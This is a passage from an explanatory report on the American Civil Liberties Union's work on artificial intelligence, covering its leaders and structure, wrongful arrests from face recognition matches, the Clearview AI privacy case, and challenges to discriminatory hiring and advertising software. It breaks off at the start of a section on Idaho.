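# The American Civil Liberties Union on artificial intelligence: its leaders, court cases and positions on legislation

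## Who leads the ACLU's work on AI

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is the largest civil liberties organisation in the United States. It was founded in 1920 in response to the Palmer Raids, a federal round-up of immigrants and suspected radicals. Its lawyers have since defended clients across the political spectrum, including the American Nazis who wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois, and the National Rifle Association. It now also works on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly on software that identifies, scores or sorts people, such as police face recognition, hiring tests and programs that set welfare benefits. The ACLU of New Jersey's *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (2026) describes a concern with tools that replace human judgement in high-risk decisions, which began well before "AI" came to mean chatbots.

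Several teams share the ACLU's work on AI, and no one person leads it. Esha Bhandari comes closest, as director of the Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project, the national team for free expression, surveillance and new technology. Racial justice lawyers, Washington lobbyists, the ACLU's own technologists and the state offices do the rest of the work. Anthony Romero, the executive director, has a limited record on AI.

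### Two organisations and their affiliates

Two legally separate national organisations share the ACLU name. The American Civil Liberties Union, Inc. (the Union) is a social welfare organisation under tax law, so it may lobby without a fixed limit, but donors cannot deduct their gifts from taxable income. The ACLU Foundation is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts, but the law allows it only limited lobbying. The Foundation therefore does most of the litigation. The ACLU's *Privacy Statement* (2025) names a third body, the Voter Education Fund, a political action committee that the ACLU launched in 2024.

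In the year to March 2024, the Union paid the national political director, the chief technology officer and Romero, while the Foundation paid the national legal director, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *American Civil Liberties Union Inc*. A lawsuit over a false face match is therefore Foundation work, while a letter asking senators to strike an AI clause from a bill is Union work, even where the same experts advise on both.

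Both the Foundation and the Union took in far more money in the year of Donald Trump's second election. ProPublica's *American Civil Liberties Union Foundation Inc* shows that the Foundation's revenue rose by about two thirds, from $185.1 million in the year to March 2024 to $306.8 million in the year to March 2025, when it spent $245.5 million. The Union's revenue rose from $142.7 million to $222.1 million over the same period, and it spent $185.6 million in the later year, according to *American Civil Liberties Union Inc* on Grantable, a fundraising database that draws on tax filings. Adding the two organisations' totals together would count any transfers between them twice. None of these totals shows how much the ACLU spends on AI.

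The best recent staff figures come from Romero. In *Inside the ACLU's Docket* (2026), a Stanford Legal podcast episode from February, he said the ACLU had about 700 people at its national headquarters and another 1,600 in its state offices, with 500 full-time litigators across the organisation. He gave no membership count, but thought there were probably fewer members than at the end of Trump's first term.

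Those 1,600 people work for the affiliates, which are state-level ACLU organisations, each with its own staff and board. The affiliates cover every state, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., and often bring cases jointly with the national office. Romero argues that this arrangement gives the ACLU local knowledge. The Minnesota office, for example, can watch whether federal agents there obey a court order, which nobody in New York could do.

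This arrangement matters even more for AI, because city police and state agencies buy much of the disputed software and state legislatures can regulate it. Some affiliates have run technology programmes for decades. Nicole Ozer founded the one at the ACLU of Northern California and directed it from 2004 to 2025. She is now executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Kade Crockford directs the Massachusetts affiliate's technology and justice programmes and was listed as a speaker at the national AI summit in December 2026.

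### Anthony Romero

Romero took office seven days before the attacks of September 11, 2001. He is the sixth executive director and the longest-serving since the founder, Roger Baldwin, stepped down in 1950. His official ACLU biography credits him with growing the organisation twelvefold. Its long list of causes from his tenure includes Guantánamo, same-sex marriage and free speech on social media, but not AI.

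AI did not come up in the Stanford interview either. Romero sorted the current work into three "buckets": government retaliation against people who disagree with it, attacks on politically weak groups, and the defence of checks and balances. AI surveillance could fit into any of the three. He also said that he keeps his law licence paid up and lets "the real lawyers argue these cases".

He said that at least six Silicon Valley donors who gave the ACLU large sums during Trump's first term have stopped giving, and that the franker ones admit they do not want to provoke the administration. He did not connect this with the ACLU's criticism of AI companies, and nothing in his account suggests that the criticism was the reason. Still, the ACLU now has less Silicon Valley funding to lose.

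Romero contributes to the AI work mostly through the ACLU's budget, its state offices and his choice of senior staff. His newest deputy on the programme side is Yasmin Cader, who was a public defender for two decades and later a deputy legal director of the ACLU. *250th Anniversary Marks Moment of Both Commemoration and Reckoning* (Cader, 2026), written on 1 July 2026 as she became deputy executive director for program, strategy, and culture, is about the unfinished promise of the Declaration of Independence and does not mention technology. Cecillia Wang, national legal director since October 2024, oversees litigation. She made her career in immigrants' rights and won the birthright citizenship case at the Supreme Court in June 2026.

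### The Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project

One level down, AI is an explicit part of people's jobs. Bhandari succeeded Ben Wizner, best known as the principal legal adviser to Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The ACLU's biographies don't date the handover, but it had probably happened by 15 October 2025, when the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) introduced Wizner as deputy legal director. According to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Ben Wizner*, he now also heads the Center for Democracy, the division that covers free speech, privacy, immigrants' rights, voting rights and national security.

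Bhandari's own cases relate fairly directly to AI. In *Sandvig v. Barr* she represented researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination, which can mean opening fake accounts and comparing what each one sees. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, for breaking the sites' terms of use. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that such testing does not violate the act. Without the freedom to run these tests, outsiders would have little way to check a company's algorithm except by asking the company. Bhandari has since co-written a book, *Auditing AI*, and served on the law enforcement subcommittee of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the president. The ACLU also lists her as a board member of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded in 2016 by large technology companies, including some whose products her colleagues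 criticise.

Nathan Freed Wessler, a deputy director of the project, leads its work on face recognition, including the wrongful arrest cases. He also argued *Carpenter v. United States* before the Supreme Court in 2017. Police had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records without a warrant, relying on older rulings that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches does not cover information people give to a business. In 2018 the Court voted five to four not to extend that rule to location records, because they reveal nearly all of a person's movements and anyone who carries a phone creates them. Police now generally need a warrant to obtain these records.

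The reasoning in *Carpenter* applies to AI, although the case did not involve it. Following one man for four months once took a team of detectives, and the cost protected most people from it. When a machine makes such tracking cheap, the old right protects very little unless it covers that tracking too. The project makes much the same argument about face recognition and camera networks. It has to win that argument separately, though, because the majority in *Carpenter* called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

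Jay Stanley, senior policy analyst, does the project's writing for the public. He joined from the market research firm Forrester, about a month before Romero, and edits the Free Future blog on emerging technology. The articles the ACLU lists for him from the winter of 2025–26 dealt with licence plate readers, drones, digital identity and shops that use face recognition on customers. The project has employed technologists as well as lawyers. An older ACLU staff list includes Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a software developer who works on internet security standards, and Vera Eidelman, a lawyer who sought public access to the secret algorithms that prosecutors use in criminal trials.

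### Racial justice, Washington and the ACLU's own technology

Another team, the Racial Justice Program, does most of the work on algorithmic discrimination. ReNika Moore was its director at the time of the first AI summit in July 2025 and was listed as a speaker for the second. She and Olga Akselrod, a lawyer in the programme, work on hiring software, including the complaints against companies that make or use it. Ming-Qi Chu, deputy director of the Women's Rights Project as of December 2026, approaches the same subject through employment law. They have been able to consult Marissa Gerchick, whose title in July 2025 was data science manager and algorithmic justice specialist.

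Jina John currently handles AI policy for the ACLU in Washington. In September the ACLU (2026) described her as senior policy counsel on AI in its National Political Advocacy Department. Cody Venzke's position is less clear. In July 2025 the trade publication Broadband Breakfast called him senior policy counsel, a lobbying title, in *ACLU Hosts Summit on Potential Pitfalls, Promises of AI* (2025), and he talked mostly about legislation at that event. But the ACLU's *Summit Wrap-Up* lists him as a senior staff attorney in Bhandari's project. The ACLU is the better authority on its own staff, so it is safer to count him among the project's lawyers.

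Ijeoma Mbamalu, the ACLU's first chief technology officer, manages its data systems and the technology behind its fundraising and communications, so her interest in AI is partly that of a customer. Mbamalu (2025) said the ACLU's own adoption of AI depends on trust between its technical and programme staff, and between the organisation and the public.

She was also the public face of the ACLU's first AI summit, held in New York on 10 July 2025. Speakers came from Amnesty International, the Mozilla Foundation, the AI company Hugging Face and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risk. Views of the technology were mixed. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, described AI as a way to close the gap in power between those who create and those who only consume. Deborah Archer, the ACLU's president, wanted the people with the most to lose to help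 design the systems, not just test them at the end.

By early December 2026 the ACLU was advertising a second summit, called "Democracy x AI". ACLU's *Civil Rights in the Digital Age* (2026) says one purpose is to make the ACLU the civil rights organisation that others look to for guidance on AI. The speakers include Charlotte Burrows, who as chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, launched its first initiative on AI.

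### What the legal tools can do

These people have five main tools, and much of the ACLU's record on AI makes sense only with their limits in mind.

A lawsuit is the ACLU's most powerful tool. A court can order a government agency to stop, award money to a victim or strike down a law, and a settlement can bind a police department to rules that no statute imposes. But a suit needs a client whom the practice has harmed, and people seldom know that an algorithm played a part. Suits are also slow, and winning against one defendant may not stop the others. Romero complained that lawyers must fight immigration raids "raid by raid, site by site", with his 500 litigators facing a Justice Department of 9,000 lawyers. Police technology poses a similar difficulty, since the country has some 18,000 law enforcement agencies. In 2025 the Supreme Court made things harder by restricting nationwide injunctions,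 which let a single judge block a federal policy for everyone. The ACLU responded in the birthright citizenship case by suing again on behalf of a class of children.

An agency complaint asks a regulator to investigate. It costs much less than a lawsuit, and the regulator can demand documents that an outsider would never see. For most federal claims of job discrimination, a worker must file such a complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC or a state counterpart before going to court. But the regulator decides how thoroughly to investigate, and its priorities can change with its leadership. For example, a later EEOC chair can drop Burrows's AI initiative.

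When the public does not know what the government is doing, the ACLU can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. The ACLU has brought such a suit for records on the NSA's use of AI. Winning a FOIA case produces documents, often with the most interesting lines blacked out on national security grounds, but does not stop the practice itself. The act does not cover private companies or city police, though states have their own records laws. FOIA is useful mostly because the documents can supply facts for a later lawsuit or bill.

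An amicus brief is a written argument filed by someone who is not a party to the case. The ACLU can file one without having a client, and can use it to raise a technical or constitutional point that the parties have missed. The judges may ignore the brief, and the ACLU has no say over whether the parties settle or appeal.

It is hard to measure how much all this achieves. The ACLU (2026) counted 239 legal actions against the second Trump administration by mid-January 2026. Of these, 139 were lawsuits, and the rest included records requests, amicus briefs and agency complaints. It put the success rate of the lawsuits at 64 percent. The ACLU counts delaying or diluting a policy as a success, as well as defeating it, so the figure is a poor guide to how many cases it will finally win. The figure also covers every subject from deportation to school libraries.

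Lobbying can secure a general rule before anyone is harmed, which no court case can do. It can also stop a bad rule, as John was trying to do in September 2026 when she opposed a clause in a cryptocurrency bill that would let companies seek waivers from financial regulation for AI experiments. The ACLU says it helped keep 86 percent of the 37 federal bills and amendments it opposed in 2025 from becoming law, but most bills in Congress die whether or not anyone opposes them. The state figures are stronger evidence of its influence. In the same year, 26 affiliates helped enact 51 state laws, along with 33 executive and municipal actions, though few of these can have concerned AI. A lobbyist who persuades one chamber must still persuade the other. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, reported for the Massachusetts affiliate that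 the state Senate had passed the data privacy bill the affiliate wanted. In February 2026 the House was still considering its own version.

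## Face recognition: wrongful arrests, face databases and street surveillance

Face recognition software turns each face into a faceprint, a numerical description of its features, and compares the faceprint from an image with stored ones to find the most similar faces. The ACLU objects to three uses of the software, each of which raises a different legal question. When police search a database for a suspect, the question is whether the result justifies an arrest. When a company builds a database of billions of faceprints, the question is whether it needs people's consent. When cameras or phones scan people in public, the question is whether the government may identify people it does not suspect of anything.

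### Why a match is only a lead

Suppose police search 10 million stored faces for a suspect, using software that wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. The search produces about 100 wrong candidates. If the suspect is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 101 people. If he is not in the database, all 100 are innocent. Software 100 times as accurate would still produce one wrong candidate on average, and that person would probably look a lot like the suspect.

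The numbers are only an illustration, and real error rates vary widely with the software and the photo. Errors are more likely when the image is blurred or shadowed, or when the face is partly covered or at an angle to the camera. Security footage often has several of these problems at once.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned an expired driver's licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. Williams had been nowhere near the store. Detroit police then showed a line-up including his photo to a Shinola security contractor, who had not been at the store and had seen the thief only in the same poor footage. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young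 daughters, and held him for 30 hours. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match.

The ACLU, its Michigan affiliate and a University of Michigan law clinic sued the detective, the city and the police chief in April 2021. Their main claim rested on the Fourth Amendment, which requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed the crime. A magistrate had signed the warrant, which usually protects the officer who asked for it. But the ACLU argued that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving out facts that showed how weak the match and the line-up were. It also blamed the city for having no policy on face recognition and failing to train its officers.

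Detroit settled the case in June 2024 without admitting liability, so the court did not rule on whether the arrest was constitutional. The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. It also accepted detailed rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) lists in full.

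The most important rule is that police may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up identification. They also need independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records, and they need some independent evidence before they hold a photo line-up. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the old practice a "rigged lineup". The software picks someone because he looks like the thief, police place him among people who look less like the thief, and the witness naturally chooses him. The witness's choice seems to confirm the match but mostly repeats the software's comparison. Detroit's police chief, James White, conceded in 2023 that a line-up can be tainted this way.

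Other rules address specific failures in the Williams case. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may now view a line-up, which would have excluded the Shinola contractor. The officer running the line-up must not know which person is the suspect and must show the photos one at a time. Police may use face recognition only for serious violent crimes and the most serious form of home invasion, so today they could not use it to search for a shoplifter. They must also report how many other photos of the same person were in the database. If the database held five photos of Williams and the software returned only one, the other four would be evidence against the match.

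Detroit also had to audit its face recognition cases since 2017 and tell prosecutors about any arrest based on a match alone or on just a match and a line-up. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. After that, the city's police commissioners could weaken the rules. The agreement binds no other department, and the ACLU considers it second best to a ban. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told Metro Times that lawmakers should still ban police use of face recognition.

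### The wrongful-arrest cases of 2026

In June 2021, guards at an Oklahoma military base found a Maryland warrant for Kimberlee Williams, who had never been to Maryland. Her case is unrelated to the Detroit case. Someone had impersonated customers at Maryland bank branches and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security photo to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. An unknown person on the list ran the photo through unknown software and sent back Williams's name.

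One Montgomery County detective wrote that he was unsure how the bank had identified her and wanted "a separate verification". The only one seems to have been a second detective's comparison of the photos. He told the magistrate that the bank had "developed" her as the suspect, without mentioning face recognition. She spent six months in jails in two states before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

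The deadline for a malicious prosecution suit has passed, so the ACLU wrote to three Maryland police departments instead. In its letter to Montgomery County, the ACLU (2026) asked for an apology and for policy changes so that police stop relying on searches by outsiders and stop counting a human's comparison of two similar faces as independent evidence. The letter cannot compel either change, but it put her case on the public record.

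The ACLU, the ACLU of Florida and a private law firm represent Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, in a suit against police over his arrest. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) announced the suit on 10 June. In August 2024 police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. They had a face recognition match, and an employee had picked his photo from a line-up. According to the ACLU, police did not tell the court that another employee had called the suspect a "regular", or that licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's car nearby.

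According to Dillon's lawsuit, the software reported a 93 percent match. The score measures how similar two faceprints are. It does not mean there is a 93 percent chance that they belong to the same person, because that chance also depends on how many people's faces the software searched and whether the suspect's was among them.

In September 2023, a casino's face recognition system in Reno, Nevada, misidentified Jason Killinger, a truck driver, and a police officer arrested him. IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* describes the alert as a "100% match". The casino has settled with him, and a federal judge has let him add the city as a defendant. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, began supporting him in September 2026.

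A city does not have to pay simply because one of its officers broke the law. Killinger must show that the city's own policy, custom or poor training caused the violation, so *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) focuses on what Reno taught its officers. The suit alleges that Reno officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. A single mistaken arrest cannot prove that allegation.

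A November ruling in Kentucky should help all these plaintiffs, although ID Tech mentions no ACLU role in the case. A detective in Florence had relied on a face match to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Other courts need not follow the ruling, and it leaves open the harder question of whether a match is enough for an arrest when a witness picks out the same face.

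### The police defence

Police say officers, not software, decide on arrests. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system used in Dillon's case, told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that its training describes the technology as "an investigative tool only" and that results are never "matches". The office said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to arrest Dillon based on a result, and that only officers who make such arrests are liable.

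In most of the known wrongful arrests involving face recognition, a competent officer could have cleared the suspect within a day. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, point out that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted.

The ACLU replies that police have already tried such warnings. In most of the known cases, officers had been told that a match was only a lead and made the arrest anyway. Many thought they had followed the rule because a witness or a colleague had agreed that the faces looked alike. At least seven of the wrongful arrests came after a witness identified the suspect in a line-up. The ACLU therefore wants departments to specify exactly what counts as further evidence, as Detroit now does.

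The ACLU knew of 14 wrongful arrests involving face recognition in April 2026 and 15 by June. Nobody has a national count of searches or of the correct arrests that followed, so these figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate. They are also probably too low, because Kimberlee Williams's warrant did not mention face recognition and other defendants may never learn that police used it.

Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. In tests published in 2019 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that evaluates this software, some programs falsely matched Asian and Black faces up to 100 times as often as white ones. The most accurate search programs showed much smaller gaps. The choice of software therefore matters a great deal, but the police in Kimberlee Williams's case did not know which program had produced her name.

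### Clearview AI and the right to take faceprints

Clearview AI built a database of more than three billion faceprints from photos on the internet and offered it to police, companies and wealthy individuals. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so the ACLU needed a law that applied to private companies.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before it captures a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint or faceprint. The reasoning is that people can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password. The ACLU sued under the act in an Illinois court in May 2020, together with its state affiliate and groups that work with immigrants, sex workers and survivors of domestic violence.

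Clearview replied that the law violated its freedom of speech. It argued that the photos were already public and that its app, like a search engine, collected public information and gave customers the results. Because the First Amendment protects "the creation and dissemination of information", the company said, Illinois could not make it ask everyone's permission first. The argument was serious, and some free speech scholars supported it. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Surreply to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* answers an amicus brief by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer and a clinic at Duke.

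The ACLU, which has defended free speech for a century, did not want to weaken protection for publishing photos. It argued that posting a picture is speech, but that measuring the face in it to create a permanent identifier is conduct, which the state can regulate. It compared this to extracting DNA from a water bottle that someone left in public without agreeing to a genetic test.

Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson let the case go ahead in August 2021, though she did not fully accept the ACLU's distinction. According to the EFF, which had filed its own brief against Clearview, she held that faceprinting involves expression and deserves some First Amendment protection. She therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting more speech than necessary. The consent rule met that test because it protects privacy by returning control to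 the person whose face is scanned. A law that banned faceprinting even with consent might be harder to defend under the same test.

The two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and to stop offering free trials to individual officers. Illinois residents can ask the company to block their faces from search results.

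But federal agencies and police outside Illinois could continue to buy the service. Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business* makes this point in its title, and Clearview called the settlement "a huge win", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*. The ACLU had still prevented a future in which any shop or stalker could use Clearview to find a stranger's name. The ban on sales to Illinois police ends in May 2027.

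### Scanning people in public

In live scanning, police start with a watch list and check everyone who passes a camera against it, the reverse of the usual search. If 100,000 people pass the cameras each day and the list has 100 faces, the system makes 10 million comparisons a day. At the error rate used earlier, that means about 100 false alarms a day, each of which could send an officer after an innocent person.

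The Washington Post revealed in May 2025 that New Orleans police had for two years received automatic alerts, without telling the public, from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with more than 200 face recognition cameras. A 2022 city ordinance had allowed police to use the technology only to look for particular suspects in violent crimes. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April 2025, and the city council later considered a measure to permit them. In May 2025, Project NOLA said its cameras had spotted two men who had escaped from the city's jail, which gave supporters a good example. The ACLU objects that finding those two men meant scanning everyone else on the street.

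Federal immigration agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that photographs a person's face and searches government records for a match. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that a Homeland Security document sets out plans to give local police the agents' technology. Detroit's settlement bars its officers from using mobile face recognition and from using the software to check immigration status, but few cities have such a rule. Officers who scan someone on the street also have little time for the independent investigation that the ACLU demands after a match.

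Anyone seeking damages over the app faces an obstacle that Robert Williams did not, because the civil rights statute that allows such suits against city police does not cover federal agents acting under federal law. Without a statute, the Supreme Court allows very few damages suits against federal agents. A court could still order the agencies to change their practices.

Private face scanning, the issue in the Clearview case, came up again in April 2026, when a coalition letter opposed Meta's plan to add face recognition to its smart glasses. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private individuals who wear the glasses, and the Clearview settlement binds only Clearview. That leaves consent laws like the one in Illinois, but it is hard to see how a wearer could get written consent from a stranger on a train.

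### What more accurate software would change

For years the ACLU's best-known argument against face recognition was that it made mistakes. In July 2018 its Northern California affiliate bought access to Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos, and searched it for all 535 members of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested. People of colour made up about 39 percent of the false matches but 20 percent of Congress.

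The test made about 13.4 million comparisons and produced roughly one false match for every half a million. Even at that low rate, it wrongly flagged 5 percent of Congress as possible criminals.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default setting, which reported any match with a confidence score of 80 percent or more. The company said police should use at least 95 percent, and later said 99. When Amazon repeated the test at 99 percent with a larger database, it reported no false matches. The objection was fair about what the software could do, but Amazon had chosen the default, and an early police customer in Oregon later said it used no minimum score at all. A higher setting also misses more correct matches, which gives police a reason to lower it. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition in 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely the next year.

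The test is now a poor guide to the accuracy of the best software. In NIST's continuing tests, the leading programs fail to find the right person in well under 1 percent of searches of a database of 12 million good-quality police photos. At the same setting, they return a wrong person in about 3 of every 1,000 searches for someone who is not in the database. That is one false match in about four billion comparisons, far lower than the rate in the example above. However, police often search with much worse photos and may ask for a ranked list of the closest faces, whatever their scores.

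If these gains reach ordinary police work, the ACLU's case against using face recognition to find suspects will get weaker. Probable cause is a matter of probability, and courts already accept a DNA match as strong evidence. A judge could one day treat a face match from a clear photo the same way. The rules on telling magistrates how police found a suspect would still make sense, since a magistrate cannot judge a match without knowing about the photo and the software. Officers who rarely see a mistake may also stop checking for one.

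The objection to Clearview applies whether or not its matches are correct, because the company takes faceprints without consent. The objection to live scanning gets stronger as the software improves, because cameras that recognised everyone correctly could record who attended a protest, visited a clinic or met a journalist, at almost no cost. This kind of tracking troubled the Supreme Court in *Carpenter*, the phone location case, but the Court has not said whether the protection it recognised there also covers a face in a public street.

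## Algorithmic discrimination and government use of AI

Face recognition makes more mistakes with some racial groups than with others, but most of the ACLU's discrimination cases concern less conspicuous software, such as programs that determine who sees a job advertisement or who passes an online test. Workers can challenge such programs under American employment law in two ways. They can try to prove intentional discrimination, that is, that the employer treated people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Or they can rely on the rule of disparate impact, which can make a neutral practice unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

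The Supreme Court adopted the disparate impact rule in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they predicted job performance. Congress later wrote the rule into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. The worker must first show that a practice harms the group, and the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the worker can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

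This rule suits software well because a program trained on a company's past hires may favour people who resemble them, even though nobody intended it to.

### The four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an online screening test, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women pass. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, as evidence of a harmful effect.

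The ratio alone does not prove that the employer broke the law. The test may measure something the job requires, and the ratio does not show whether anyone meant to exclude women. It also does not reflect how many people were tested. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but if everyone had an even chance of passing, a gap in pass rates at least that large would appear by luck about half the time. With 100 people in each group, it would appear by luck less than once in 100 tries.

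A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out discrimination either. If 9,000 of 10,000 men and 8,000 of 10,000 women pass a test, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.89, but 1,000 more women than men have been rejected, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. For most applicants, the bigger difficulty is getting the numbers, because a rejected person knows only their own result and the employer or its software supplier has the rest.

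### Facebook's job advertisements

In the ACLU's best-known discrimination case against a technology company, the exclusion was deliberate, so the ACLU did not need these statistics. Facebook let advertisers choose the sex and age of the people who would see an ad. In September 2018 the ACLU, the Communications Workers of America and a private law firm filed charges with the EEOC against Facebook and ten employers. They alleged that the employers had shown job ads only to men and that Facebook had helped them.

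Facebook said that its policies prohibited discrimination and that it would defend its practices. In a parallel suit over housing advertisements, it also relied on the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. That defence was weaker than usual because Facebook had designed the menu advertisers used to pick their audience.

Facebook settled the ACLU's charges and four related cases in March 2019, paying just under $5 million in total. It agreed to create a separate system for job, housing and credit advertisements, in which advertisers could not target users by age, sex or postcode. Later that year, the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken the law by excluding women or older workers from seeing their advertisements.

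The settlement addressed advertisers' choices better than Facebook's own. After an advertiser picks an audience, Facebook's software predicts who in it is likely to respond and shows the advertisement mostly to them. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, bought advertisements aimed at the same broad audience and measured who saw them. The people shown their advertisements for lumber jobs were about 90 percent male, while those shown the ones for supermarket cashiers were about 85 percent female. No advertiser had asked for these imbalances, so a challenge to them would probably have to rely on disparate impact.

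### *Sandvig v. Barr* and the freedom to test

Alan Mislove, one of the researchers on that Facebook study, was also a plaintiff in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the ACLU's suit over the federal anti-hacking law. He and Christo Wilson, a colleague at Northeastern University, wanted to post fictitious jobs and applicant profiles on hiring websites to see whether the sites ranked people differently by race or sex. They argued that the First Amendment protected this work from prosecution.

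The government, as defendant, replied that the researchers faced no real threat of prosecution. Judge John Bates let the constitutional claim proceed in 2018. In 2020 he ruled that breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the act. This was the reading the ACLU wanted, but it meant he no longer needed to decide the constitutional claim, and he dismissed the case as moot without recognizing a constitutional right. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, though it left open what part contract terms might play. A website can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

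### Hiring tests: Aon, Intuit and HireVue

In May 2024 the ACLU filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against Aon, a consulting firm that sells hiring tests to employers. The complaint covered a personality test, a video interview system and a cognitive ability test. Aon had marketed its products as fair and free of bias, but the ACLU alleged that they were likely to disadvantage applicants because of race or disability. For example, the personality test scores traits such as liveliness and emotional awareness, on which an autistic person may do badly without being worse at the job.

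Because the FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, the ACLU could argue that Aon was misleading the employers who bought its tests, without resting its case on one rejected applicant. The ACLU also filed EEOC charges against Aon and an employer on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant. Aon replied that its tests followed legal and professional guidelines and that employers used them alongside other information. There is no publicly reported outcome from either agency.

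The complaint against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and HireVue, which supplies video interview software, concerns D.K., an Indigenous deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit in seasonal jobs and received good reviews. When she applied for promotion to manager in 2024, Intuit asked her to take an automated video interview. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning but did not get it, and she was rejected and advised to practise "active listening".

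The ACLU, its Colorado affiliate and other lawyers took her case to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC in March 2025. They alleged disability and race discrimination, since speech recognition can perform worse on deaf speakers and speakers of non-standard dialects. Intuit said the claims had no merit and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue said the complaint was mistaken because Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring in the interview.

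If HireVue is right, the claim that an algorithm marked D.K. down is much weaker, but the captioning claim is not, because an employer must reasonably accommodate a deaf applicant whether a machine or a person grades the interview. An investigator with access to Intuit's records could settle the factual dispute quickly. This case, too, has no publicly reported outcome.

### The federal retreat

Such an investigation became less likely in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. Supporters of the order argue that these rules push employers towards racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. In September the EEOC gave its staff until the end of the month to close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

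The order could not repeal Title VII, so a worker can still file a charge and then sue, and a judge can still apply the disparate impact rule. But the worker will usually go to court without the pass rates and technical documents that an investigator might have obtained. A private plaintiff can demand them only after persuading a judge that the complaint is plausible enough to proceed.

The race claims against Aon are the most vulnerable, because they depend heavily on a test's effects across many applicants. D.K.'s captioning claim does not require proof of disparate impact, and Colorado's agency enforces state law, which the president's order does not change. Private suits have also made some progress. In Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, a maker of hiring software, Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent. Without that theory, a company like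 Aon could argue that only the employers using its tests are responsible for them.

### Idaho's secret formula

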